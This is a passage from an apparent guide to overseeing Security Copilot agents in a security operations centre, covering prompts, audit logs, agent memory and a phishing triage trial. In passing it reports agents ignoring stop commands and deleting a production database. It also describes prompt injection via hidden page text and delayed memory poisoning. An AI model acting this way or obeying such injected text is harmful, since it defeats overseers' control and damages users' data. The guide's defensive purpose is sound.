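An analyst who has cancelled an action should check the affected account, message or ticket in the receiving system before rerunning anything. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking before a retry substantially reduced duplicates. The check catches actions that have finished, but it won't reliably catch a request that is still on its way. If repeating the action would do harm, it is also worth asking whoever runs the receiving system.

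When owners vet a plugin, they can ask whether repeating a call would duplicate its effects. MCP lets a tool declare that repeating a call is safe, and assumes that it isn't if the tool declares nothing. But these declarations are only hints, and an untrustworthy supplier can make false ones (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### The corrected sign-in prompt

Ruth's sign-in question only reads logs, so she can safely ask it again. Rerunning it unchanged might produce another 24-hour search, however. She edits it instead. If the payroll email arrived on Friday 6 November and she is working on Thursday 12 November, the new prompt could be:

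```
Use Microsoft Sentinel. Find every sign-in to employee@contoso.com
from 5 November 2026 10:00 UTC to 12 November 2026 10:00 UTC.
Search both the interactive and the non-interactive sign-in logs.
For each log, give the number of records and the dates of the
oldest and newest. List any sign-in from a new place or device.
If a log is empty, missing or unreadable, say which one.
State what you looked for and did not find, and what you
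could not check.
```

Fixed dates remove any doubt about what "the past seven days" covers, and they keep the search period the same in later reruns. If a colleague ran the original prompt on Monday 16 November, the search would reach back only to 9 November. It would miss the attacker's sign-in on Saturday 7 November, even though it ran correctly.

Naming Sentinel specifies which product to search, and naming both logs adds the background sign-ins. The record counts and dates let Ruth check the coverage quickly, and the last three lines are instructions to report any gaps.

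A prompt is still only an instruction, and a model can ignore part of it. Microsoft warns that generated code may not match the request and gives Ruth's problem as an example, telling users to confirm that the time range in the code is the one they asked for. She should open the new query and look for a line like this:

```
| where TimeGenerated between
    (datetime(2026-11-05T10:00:00Z) .. datetime(2026-11-12T10:00:00Z))
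```

If the line is there and the logs are complete, the results will include the sign-in from another country at 03:12 on Saturday. If the line still contains `ago(24h)`, she can correct the query herself and run it in Sentinel, which is probably quicker than trying a third wording of the prompt.

### Promptbooks and inherited errors

A promptbook is a saved sequence of prompts that an analyst can run again with new details. Microsoft's *Build your own promptbooks* explains how to make one from an existing session. The analyst selects the useful prompts and replaces specifics, such as the name of an attacker, with blanks for the next user to fill in. The analyst can keep the promptbook private or share it with the organisation.

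Ruth's corrected prompt would be a good candidate, with blanks for the account and the dates. Microsoft already supplies a similar prebuilt promptbook, User analysis, which it says covers sign-in data, devices and unusual activity, and takes a time range as input before it starts. This makes it harder to forget the dates, though someone should still check that the queries use them.

The prompts run in order, and each builds on the answers before it, so a mistake in an early answer can affect the later ones. Suppose a promptbook asks for the employee's sign-ins, then for the devices involved, then for a judgement on whether an attacker used the account, and finally for a report to management. If the sign-in search covers only 24 hours and misses the attacker's sign-in, the device list will omit the attacker's device. The third answer will then be that nothing points to an attacker, which is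 a fair reading of the earlier answers. Managers may read in the report that the SOC found no evidence of a break-in, with no mention that the search covered only one day.

Microsoft's incident investigation promptbooks end with an executive report for a nontechnical audience. The report is based on the preceding answers, so the analyst should check the early steps before sending it.

A "Continue on failure" setting lets a promptbook continue when a step fails. It is useful when the steps don't depend on each other, since a missing threat report needn't delay a list of devices. Using it for the sign-in search would be a mistake, because later prompts could treat a failed search as if there had been no sign-ins.

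After correcting one answer, Ruth would have to rerun the later prompts, because their answers came from the faulty search. She would also have to correct the saved promptbook, since Microsoft notes that edits in a session don't affect the original unless the user saves them. Otherwise the next analyst will start with the same flaw. Even a correct promptbook may give different results to a colleague with different permissions.

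### When repeated runs are a useful check

Microsoft warns that promptbook output can vary from one run to the next. Ruth could check an answer by running the prompt three times, but whether agreement makes the answer more trustworthy than a single run depends on why the tool makes mistakes.

Suppose each run is wrong 20% of the time. If errors are independent, meaning that one run's mistake makes another's no more likely, all three runs will be wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the organisation never collected the relevant logs, every run reads the same incomplete data and makes the same mistake. A mixture of shared and independent errors is more realistic. In the middle row of the table, missing data make all three runs wrong together 15% of the time, and independent errors bring each run's total error rate to 20%.

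| Cause of the errors | One run wrong | All three runs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 20% | 0.8% |
| Mostly missing data, with some independent slips | 20% | About 15% |
| Missing data only | 20% | 20% |

More runs can't bring the figure below the share of errors that the runs have in common. Li gives some idea of how large that share can be. In 868 test cases repeated under identical conditions, the two runs agreed 96% of the time on whether the agent duplicated an action, far more often than they would by chance. The test covered actions, not log searches, but it is a reason not to assume that runs are independent.

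Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If one run finds a sign-in from abroad and another doesn't, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and Ruth can compare the queries to see why. Rerunning the prompt is also quite likely to expose a detail the model made up, if it makes up a different one next time. Rerunning does almost nothing to fix a gap in the data, which calls for a different search or source.

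People often choose the wrong kind of check without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an AI agent's work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An analyst who reruns a prompt and gets three matching answers could become overconfident in the same way.

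Rerunning can even make a wrong conclusion more likely if the analyst keeps only the answer they prefer. Suppose an attacker has used the account, and each run independently has a 20% chance of missing this. An analyst who expects a false alarm might rerun the prompt until the answer is "no suspicious activity". The chance of getting that wrong answer at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, within three runs and 67% within five. An analyst with a long queue could easily do this in good faith, mistaking the first alarming answer for a glitch.

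The remedy is to keep every version of the prompt and every answer, with a short reason for each change. "Changed to fixed dates because the first query covered 24 hours" is a good reason. "Tried again" beside two discarded warnings should make a reviewer suspicious. It also helps to set the number of runs before seeing any answers.

It isn't clear whether Security Copilot keeps the earlier answer when someone reruns a prompt. Microsoft lets owners export prompts and their responses, and its connector for other software gives prompts and evaluations (the runs that produce answers) separate IDs, so one prompt could have several saved answers. But Merill's *SecurityCopilotWorkspaces.ReadWrite.All* lists an execution count among an evaluation's properties, so a rerun might instead update the existing record. An owner can check by rerunning a test prompt and seeing whether the export contains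 both answers. Until then, analysts should copy the earlier answer into the ticket before they rerun anything.

### Steering and stopping an agent

Editing the original prompt is too late when an agent has already worked for, say, an hour, and impossible when an alert started the agent and nobody wrote a prompt. Steering means sending a new instruction while the agent works, without ending the session.

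Steering a running agent differs from editing its prompt. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, GitHub's coding agent follows a steering message only after it finishes its current tool call, so steering can't prevent a mistake in that call. Stopping the session ends the run but keeps any changes the agent has already pushed to the shared code. Steering isn't available for other companies' agents on GitHub, so users may have to stop those and start again.

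An effective stop also has to work when the agent doesn't cooperate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting a user's inbox and carried on despite repeated stop commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also treats reversing an agent's effects as a separate duty from halting it, and assigns that duty to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. Perception's option to stop a session halts the agent but doesn't reverse its effects. A SOC that buys an agent should find out whether the SOC, the vendor or both would be responsible for reversing them.

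Someone also has to be there to cancel an agent that starts overnight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. If nobody is awake when the agent starts, only the limits and the later review are possible.

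### Whether people interrupt in time

The best records of interruptions come from programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from people who had agreed to share them. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked. These rates are close to the lower end of the range Anthropic reported. Users pushed back far more often once the agent had finished, after about 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

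Correcting an agent after it acts suits programming, because a developer can usually discard bad code before anyone uses it. An analyst who objects after an agent has disabled an account is too late to prevent the harm. The programmers also had little time to step in, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds.

Developers seem to distinguish between intervening while an agent works and approving its actions beforehand. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly when it strayed from the task. But 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

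Watching an agent work is difficult even for someone who is trying. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them from some tricks they hadn't identified. But eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

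Sometimes an agent acts too quickly for anyone to stop it. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. *The Law of Stop* (2026) found that a stop of some kind occurred in 32% of recorded incidents involving agents, compared with 18% of those involving non-agentic tools. The higher figure doesn't show that people stop agents in time, because it includes every kind of stop the study counted, and an agent that someone stopped before it did any harm would probably never have become a recorded incident.

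None of these studies covers security tools. A SOC can gather some evidence itself by having an agent quarantine 100 test messages, stopping it after the first few, and counting how many more it moves. The team should then time how long it takes to restore all the moved messages. The team could also test steering by changing the instruction halfway through, much as *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) does with web agents, and checking whether the agent's remaining actions follow the new instruction.

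## Keeping records and correcting the tool for later runs

Rerunning a prompt fixes one answer for an analyst who is still at the screen. If an agent made the mistake overnight, the SOC may not discover it for days. The SOC must then use the audit log to find out what the agent did. It must also keep the agent from repeating the mistake, which it can do by correcting the agent's memory. Microsoft calls log data invaluable for responding to incidents but says it doesn't prevent attacks.

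### How the audit log differs from the process log

| | Process log | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | The analyst waiting for an answer | Investigators and compliance staff |
| What it contains | The steps behind one answer | Who used or changed the tool, when, and references to what it accessed |
| How long it lasts | Probably as long as the session | 180 days by default, and up to 10 years with extra licences |
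| Who can interfere with it | The user, by deleting the session | An administrator, by turning logging off |

When a user deletes a session, Microsoft makes the session's data inaccessible after 30 days and then erases it. Microsoft's service logs still keep session data for up to 90 days. An attacker who took over an analyst's account could delete a session to hide what they had asked, so a SOC needs a record that its users don't control.

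An administrator with the right role can still turn off auditing for the whole organisation, although Microsoft records who did so, when, and from which IP address. While auditing is off, searches of the audit log return nothing and Sentinel can't fetch audit data. A SOC that relies on Sentinel to alert it when auditing is turned off should test whether the alert arrives.

### Turning on logging in Purview

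Security Copilot sends its audit records to Microsoft Purview, the company's product for protecting and governing data, only if someone turns this on. According to Microsoft, a Security Administrator can do so during the initial setup or later on the owner settings page. Auditing must also be on in Purview itself. It is on by default for most organisations, but not for those with small-business licences.

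The instructions for Security Copilot require a separate setting for auditing, so an owner should check it. In a general article on Copilot auditing that also covers Security Copilot, Microsoft says customers with auditing enabled don't need to take extra steps, which could mislead an owner.

Microsoft says logs are usually available within 24 hours of enabling the feature, but it gives no separate figure for how quickly later entries appear. A SOC should assume that the audit log is too slow to help it stop an agent.

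The audit log records changes to settings, agents, plugins and promptbooks, and notes when a user prompted Security Copilot or an agent. It doesn't contain the text of the prompt or the answer, so an investigator with only this log could learn that Ruth asked something at 10:00 on Thursday, but not what she asked. Purview stores that text in a separate tool, Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI, where the customer needs a policy to capture it. *Microsoft Purview Powering Data Security and Compliance for Security Copilot* (Blundo, 2025) explains how to turn the policy on and where reviewers can read the captured conversations.

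Some organisations need to keep records for longer than 180 days. ASD, the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends keeping certain types of log for at least seven years. Microsoft says a new retention policy doesn't change entries already in the log. Longer retention also requires a licence for the user whose action produced the record. It isn't clear how that rule applies to an agent with its own identity, so a customer should ask before relying on it.

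Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents had failed to record four kinds of administrative change, and still missed two of them intermittently after a fix. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw, since fixed, that reportedly let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise files without leaving an audit entry. Neither case involved Security Copilot, but an owner can test its logging by changing a harmless plugin setting and checking for the entry a day later.

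### What an investigator needs

An investigator needs six things to reconstruct an action. The last column compares them with the common fields that Microsoft lists for Copilot audit records, though Security Copilot may not fill in every field.

| Record | Question it answers | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and its edits | What did the person ask for? | DSPM for AI, if a policy captured the text |
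| The identity used | Who or what acted, and with whose permissions? | User and agent fields in the audit record |
| The plugin and its parameters | Which system did the tool contact, and what did it request? | The audit record names the plugin, but no listed field holds the parameters |
| The data returned | What information did the model have? | The audit record refers to files and other resources but doesn't copy them |
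| The approval and who gave it | Did a person agree to this action? | No listed field; Perception's sessions record people's responses |
| The result | What changed? | The product where the change happened, such as Defender |

Microsoft's published list of the operations it records for Security Copilot doesn't include a separate event for editing or cancelling a prompt. An agent may run without a prompt, and the investigator then needs to know the agent's version and what was in its memory at the time.

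In the payroll example, the phishing agent wrongly closes the alert at 9:00 and an analyst reopens it at 14:00. A week later, a manager asks why the agent closed it. The investigator starts with Defender, which shows that the agent classified the alert as a false positive. The audit record lists the agent's own identity, so nobody closed the alert by hand. If the agent had been running on Ruth's account, the investigator would first have had to find out whether she or the agent closed it. The SOC's rules required no approval, and the employee's report started the run, so there is no approver or prompt to look for. The agent's steps show that it opened the link in the email at 8:58 and found nothing suspicious.

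The investigator now needs to know what page the agent received. There are at least three possibilities, and each calls for a different response:

- The attacker was still showing a harmless page and put up the false sign-in page later. The agent described the page correctly, and the SOC should have it check links more than once.
- The false sign-in page was already there and the agent misjudged it. The agent needs correcting.
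- The page contained hidden text telling AI tools that it was safe. The SOC should look for other alerts that the same prompt injection may have affected.

Without a saved copy of the page, the investigator can't continue. Opening the link again shows only what is there now, and the attacker may have taken the page down. The other records are easier to replace. The investigator can find the approval rule in the SOC's settings and the alert's status in Defender, and a reference is enough for an email that is still in the mailbox.

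The agent's explanation can't replace a page that wasn't saved, because the model may have misdescribed the page. Microsoft says the agent's decisions, reasoning and actions appear in Defender as a decision tree and go to the audit log, but doesn't say whether the agent keeps the pages it visits. A SOC can find out by opening an alert the agent closed last month and looking for the page.

### How one correction changes later verdicts

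If Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent (formerly the Phishing Triage Agent) misjudged the page, an analyst can correct it for later runs. The agent now handles some cloud and identity alerts, but it accepts corrections only on email and collaboration alerts.

The analyst changes the alert's classification in Defender and writes a reason. By default, Microsoft only stores the reason for later review. If the analyst selects "Use this feedback to teach the agent", the agent turns the reason into a lesson, which the analyst can preview and save to the agent's memory. The agent then uses the lesson as evidence when it evaluates similar emails.

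A correction to one alert can affect hundreds of later verdicts. This saves analysts from repeatedly correcting the same mistake if the lesson is right, but a lesson that wrongly makes the agent more lenient produces false negatives.

### The training supplier exception

In the FAQ on its early agents, Microsoft gives the example of an analyst who tells the phishing agent that emails from hrtools.com come from the company's HR training supplier, and that it shouldn't flag them as phishing unless a link leads to malware.

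An attacker could gain control of that domain, for example by breaking into the supplier or by registering the domain after the supplier lets it lapse. The attacker could then email the company's staff about a compulsory course, with a link to a fake sign-in page. The email would pass the usual sender checks because it does come from hrtools.com. The page would steal passwords but contain no malware, so the exception's "unless" clause wouldn't apply. If 40 employees reported the email, the agent might close all 40 alerts.

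The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or even need to know the exception exists. The agent might still detect the attack, since a lesson is only one piece of evidence, but Microsoft doesn't say how much weight the agent gives it.

Whether the exception is worth this risk depends on how much work it saves. If analysts spend five minutes clearing each false alarm and the supplier's emails cause 30 a year, the exception saves two and a half hours a year. That is a small benefit for making a phishing attack easier. At 30 false alarms a week, it would save 130 hours a year, a much better reason to have it.

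A narrower exception would also reduce the risk. The analyst could write that course announcements from one address at hrtools.com are legitimate unless the email, or a page it links to, asks for a password, payment or bank details. If the supplier's real site requires staff to sign in, the agent may still flag some genuine emails, but analysts can check those.

### Misunderstood and conflicting feedback

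According to Microsoft's FAQ, the agent doesn't summarise how it has interpreted a correction, so an analyst can't check its interpretation, and the interface doesn't indicate when corrections conflict. Microsoft advises users to write feedback clearly and review existing feedback regularly.

Both limits look out of date for the phishing agent. According to Microsoft's instructions for it, "Evaluate feedback" shows the analyst the proposed lesson and checks it against earlier feedback. The FAQ also covers five other agents, and customers who use those should check whether the limits still apply.

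The conflict check may miss some conflicts. Suppose one lesson treats any general request to verify an account as phishing, and another treats mail from hrtools.com as legitimate. The lessons conflict only when an email from hrtools.com asks someone to verify an account. Microsoft describes the check as comparing feedback on similar emails, so it might not detect this conflict before such an email arrives. An analyst could send the agent a test email that matches both lessons and see which one it follows.

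Attackers may also try to write to an AI tool's memory directly. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft (2026), a shared document contains hidden instructions that do nothing when an assistant first reads them. Days later, an unrelated message triggers them, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory. The phishing agent is less exposed to this because a person has to save each lesson, but an attacker with a stolen analyst account could also save one.

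Microsoft recommends recording where each memory came from and checking that it is still relevant and unaltered before using it. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in the audit log, where a SOC can set alerts on them. Microsoft's list of Security Copilot operations has no separate event for a new lesson, so the agent's feedback page is the better place to look for one.

### Who can change the memory, and when exceptions should expire

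The feedback page lists each correction with its author, date, original wording, resulting lesson and status. Anyone with read permissions can view the page. Users need at least the same permissions as the agent to teach it, and only a Security Administrator can reject feedback.

Adding a lesson is therefore easier than removing one. Ruth could save an exception by herself at the end of a long shift, and it would apply to the next similar email. If she noticed the mistake an hour later, she would need an administrator to reject it. Because missed attacks are harder to notice than false alarms, a SOC can require a colleague to read any lesson that makes the agent more lenient before the analyst saves it.

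Microsoft's FAQ says administrators can view, edit and delete the memory. The newer instructions explain how to reject feedback, which stops the agent from using it but keeps the entry on the page. Rejecting feedback is usually better than deleting it, because an investigator may later need to know which feedback was active when the agent closed an alert. Removing the agent deletes all of its feedback, so the SOC should copy the list first.

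The feedback page has no field for an expiry date, so the SOC has to track expiry itself. A simple routine would be:

1. When an analyst saves an exception, record its feedback ID, the reason, the person responsible and an expiry date. Ninety days is a reasonable start, or the end of the supplier's contract if that is sooner.
2. Each month, review the exceptions that are about to expire. Confirm with whoever manages the contract that the company still uses the supplier and that the supplier still uses the domain.
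3. Read a sample of the alerts the agent closed under the exception. If nobody has reported an email from the supplier since the last review, the exception isn't saving any work.
4. Renew the exception with a new date, or have an administrator reject it.
5. Don't wait for the date if the supplier reports a breach or an attacker takes over the account of the analyst who wrote the lesson. Reject the lesson immediately.

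Rejecting a lesson affects only future alerts. If an attacker has controlled hrtools.com since 1 November and the SOC rejects the exception on 20 November, someone still has to recheck the alerts the agent closed in between. Exceptions should also expire within the audit log's retention period. With the default setting, an entry from 1 January disappears around 30 June, so a reviewer who first looks at a January exception in September won't find the records from its early months.

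### Whether anyone reads the records

There is very little evidence that organisations read these records. CIAOPS (2026), a blog for IT practitioners, says most managed service providers (companies that run other firms' IT) never look at their clients' Copilot logs, but this is one practitioner's opinion and is not based on a survey. Microsoft (2026) says security teams are already investigating Copilot activity, including attempted prompt injections, but gives no figures for how many do so or what they find.

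Vendors and governments have published plenty of guidance. In June 2026, Microsoft released a guide to investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI. TechInformed reports that it warns investigators about agents that people can use without signing in, because it may be impossible to tell who was responsible for the agents' actions. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), from the US government's cyber security agency, explains how to use Microsoft's cloud logs. These guides suggest that customers need help with the logs, but they can't show whether customers read the logs.

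The evidence on agent memory is even weaker. There appear to be no published figures on how often SOCs review an agent's lessons, how many lessons turn out to be wrong, or whether expiry dates prevent missed attacks. The argument for expiry dates is based on how exceptions work.

An organisation can check whether its staff search the audit log, because Purview records when someone runs an audit search in its portal. A SOC that finds no searches in the past six months has probably not been using the log, unless its analysts read the records in Sentinel or search with a command-line tool whose searches Purview doesn't record. To learn whether reviews lead to action, the SOC can count how many lessons it rejected and how many closed alerts it reopened as a result.

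## Measuring whether reviewers catch the tool's mistakes

A SOC that counts its reopened alerts knows how many of the agent's mistakes its analysts found, but not how many they missed. To measure the share they catch, it has to plant wrong verdicts among cases with known answers, as Microsoft did when testing its phishing agent before general release.

### How the phishing trial worked

For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft to triage reported emails. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

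Bono drew 93 real emails at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers judged 11 to be malicious and 82 harmless. Each participant judged 25 emails, one at a time, and couldn't go back to earlier ones. For each email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages and safe copies of any attachments.

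Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts, and didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

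The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for reviewers to catch. To make a false negative, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached the agent's explanation from a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. To make a false positive, Bono changed the verdict on a harmless email to malicious and attached the explanation from a similar malicious email. Each queue of 25 emails had one planted mistake of each kind, plus four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts.

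This gave the agent a precision of 80%, meaning four of the five emails it flagged were malicious. Its recall, the share of malicious emails it flagged, was also 80%. Bono says both figures are close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. A notice told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct, which was accurate for the queue they saw.

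Participants who completed the task in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their combined rank for speed and accuracy. They scored four points for each malicious email they recognised and one point for each harmless email.

### What analysts gained from the agent

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unaided analysts, and that their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77% higher. Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the original 93 emails, and that analysts look only at what it flags. With the agent's precision and recall at 80% and a fifth of reports malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute. The gain in F1 fell to 48% at that level of accuracy.

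Those are still large gains. Bono attributes 83% of the extra speed to taking harmless emails out of the queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

The accuracy gain came from fewer false alarms. With the agent at 80%, precision (the share of emails analysts called malicious that were malicious) was 88%, compared with 42% for unaided analysts. But recall (the share of malicious emails they caught) was 70%, compared with 79% for unaided analysts. Adjusting for experience narrowed the gap in recall to 4 points. Bono found no statistically significant difference and concludes that working faster did not reduce protection.

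That conclusion is too strong, because a trial of this size couldn't show that recall stayed within 3 points either way, the paper's example of an acceptable change. The reported p-value implies a range from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better.

The paper's table of times also has an error. It gives 1.8 to 2.8 "seconds" per email, which is too short to open a folder of evidence and reach a verdict. The figures make sense as minutes, because 25 emails would then take a little under an hour, matching the totals of 50.5 and 56.9 in the same table.

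### The attacks analysts missed

For oversight, the most important comparison is how often analysts went wrong when the agent was right and when it was wrong.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Verdict visible | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly called harmless | Calls it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Calls it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, correctly called malicious | Calls it harmless | 12% | 18% |
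| Harmless, correctly called harmless | Calls it malicious | 14% | 35% |

In the first row, about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdict let the attack through, compared with nine of the 52 who worked alone. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 46, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The catch rate for these mistakes was 54% with the verdict visible and 83% without it. (The 46% catch rate in the earlier server example comes from the second row, where analysts missed 54% of the mistakes.)

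The last row shows the benefit of the same tendency. Analysts who saw a correct verdict of harmless raised far fewer false alarms. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found a similar pattern outside security.<br>

In that 2026 experiment, participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose well above the baseline when the model's own answer was right, but didn't improve meaningfully when it was wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when participants instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

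The order of the emails makes the phishing result harder to interpret. In the aware group, the planted false negative always came among the last 20 emails, and the other 19 were harmless. In the control group, it could come anywhere, mixed in with other attacks. After a long run of harmless emails, an analyst may start to assume the next one is harmless too, which would also produce more missed attacks and fewer false alarms.

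The blind group's results could show whether the verdicts or the order was the cause, because that group had the same order without the verdicts. If its analysts missed about 17% of the planted false negatives, the cause would be the verdicts, and if they missed about 46%, it would be the order. Bono's table omits the blind group, so the published figures can't be used to tell which it was. The verdicts seem more likely to be the main cause, since the aware group had been told how reliable they were.

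The planted mistakes may also have been easier to catch than real ones. Bono made the false negatives from attacks that the agent had recognised. An attack that fools the agent is probably more convincing and may fool people more often, in which case unaided analysts would miss more than 17%. On the other hand, Bono made sure that the false explanations didn't obviously conflict with the emails, whereas a real explanation may contain an error that reveals the mistake.

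### Whether analysts rubber-stamped malicious verdicts

Bono writes that analysts were not prone to "rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts. That is literally true. They rejected 46% of the planted false positives but only 12% of the correct malicious verdicts, so they were using some judgement.

The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that seeing the verdict made analysts no less careful with flagged emails. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 54% of the planted false positives, while unaided analysts missed 48%. Each analyst saw only one planted false positive, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points. Seeing the verdict might have made analysts somewhat better at catching these mistakes, or much worse. A trial would need more than 1,000 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points.

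Bono also points out that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. But the aware group saw most of its malicious emails among the first five, when people were still learning the task and probably working slowly. The blind group's times would help interpret this difference too.

### Why deferring to the agent was reasonable

Carelessness does not fairly explain every missed attack in the trial. If the agent clears 1,000 emails, about 50 are malicious and 950 harmless, according to the notice. An analyst as accurate as the unaided group would suspect 83% of the malicious emails, or about 42, and 35% of the harmless ones, or about 332. Only 42 of the 374 emails the analyst suspected, or 11%, would be attacks.

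An analyst who felt suspicious but accepted the agent's verdict would therefore be right about 89% of the time. The scoring also favoured accepting the verdict, which earned an average of 0.89 points, while flagging a suspicious email earned 0.44 (four points, 11% of the time). These figures assume that the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. They also describe an average suspicion, so an analyst who found a false sign-in page behind the link should still have overruled the agent.

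If a missed attack does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm, which could easily be true of a stolen password, the analyst should flag the email even though it is probably harmless. Leaving such an email unflagged can therefore be dangerous in a SOC, even if it was sensible in the trial.

Paying for speed probably encouraged deference too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, identifies common incentive structures as a cause of overreliance on AI advice and reports that a different scheme significantly reduced it. A SOC that judges its analysts mainly by how many alerts they close gives them a similar reason to agree with the agent.

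### When nobody reviews what the agent clears

At the time of the trial, the agent closed the emails it judged harmless, and analysts reviewed only those it flagged. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and recommends it. But participants in the trial judged the whole queue, so the protocol can be compared with the alternatives.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 120 emails, 96 of them correctly, and clears the other 880, including 24 malicious emails.

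Under the resolve-benign protocol, analysts review the 120 flagged emails and confirm 88% of the 96 attacks, or about 84. Nobody looks for the other 24. The SOC could also have analysts review the 880 cleared emails:

- With the verdict visible, they catch 54% of the 24 missed attacks, or about 13. At 1.8 minutes an email, this takes 26 hours.
- With the verdict hidden, they catch 83%, or about 20. At 2.4 minutes an email, this takes 35 hours.

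The table adds the review of flagged emails to each total and includes the false alarms.

| Design | Attacks found, of 120 | Harmless emails called malicious | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, analysts review everything | About 99 | About 310 | 39 hours |
| Resolve-benign | About 84 | About 13 | 5 to 6 hours |
| Cleared emails also reviewed, verdict visible | About 97 | About 133 | 32 hours |
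| Cleared emails also reviewed, verdict hidden | About 104 | About 313 | 41 hours |

Resolve-benign is by far the most efficient. Analysts find an attack for every four minutes of work, compared with about one every two hours when they review the cleared emails. A SOC that already leaves many of its alerts uninvestigated may find more attacks by spending those hours elsewhere. But 24 attacks stay in people's inboxes without further checks, and an attacker who finds a style of email that the agent clears can keep using it.

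Analysts reviewing cleared emails raise fewer false alarms and take less time when they can see the agent's verdict than when it is hidden. But they tend to agree with the agent, so the SOC spends 26 hours on review and still misses 11 of the 24 attacks. Managers may also mistakenly believe that the cleared emails were checked independently.

Reviewers find about seven more attacks when the verdict is hidden, but they spend nine more hours and wrongly flag about 300 of the cleared emails, compared with 120 when the verdict is visible. If a second person needs five minutes to resolve each false alarm, that adds 25 hours to the hidden review and 10 to the visible one. Including that time, each attack found takes about three hours of work under either design.

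Bono argues that showing analysts the cleared emails has little benefit because they are likely to agree with the agent anyway. This is a good argument against having analysts review those emails with the agent's verdict visible, but it doesn't apply when the verdict is hidden, because unaided analysts caught most of the same planted mistakes.

The choice depends heavily on the agent's recall. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, reports that one agent missed 14 of 475 attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. At those rates, an agent would flag about 117 of the 120 malicious emails, and analysts would confirm about 103 of them without reviewing anything it cleared. A hidden review of the cleared emails would then take 26 hours to find about three more attacks. But analysts would also have to judge about 234 harmless emails among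 those flagged, and might wrongly confirm more than half. *SIR-Bench* covers incidents such as password guessing and unauthorised access, so its rates may not apply to phishing.

A SOC can move an agent in that direction by requiring stronger evidence before it clears an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes instructions telling a model that people might not review the alerts it judges harmless. The model can clear an alert only if it has evidence of a benign explanation for the activity, or if the alert contains no sign of an attack. A search that finds no further threats isn't enough by itself. This rule would have helped with Ruth's sign-in question, where a search covering one day found nothing.

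*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also makes a theoretical case for changing the design as the AI tool improves, with the organisation withholding a weak tool's signal from the human, showing it when the two complement each other, and automating the decision once the tool is strong enough. According to the paper, a team can become more accurate if the AI supplies what the person lacks, even if the AI gets no better. The phishing agent's overall accuracy therefore matters less to a reviewer than whether it detects things the reviewer would miss.

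A compromise that takes less analyst time is to use resolve-benign for most emails and hide the verdict on a random 10% of the cleared ones. In the example, analysts would spend about three and a half hours reviewing 88 emails. They would find only about two attacks, but the SOC would learn roughly how many the agent lets through.

### Why productivity studies don't answer the question

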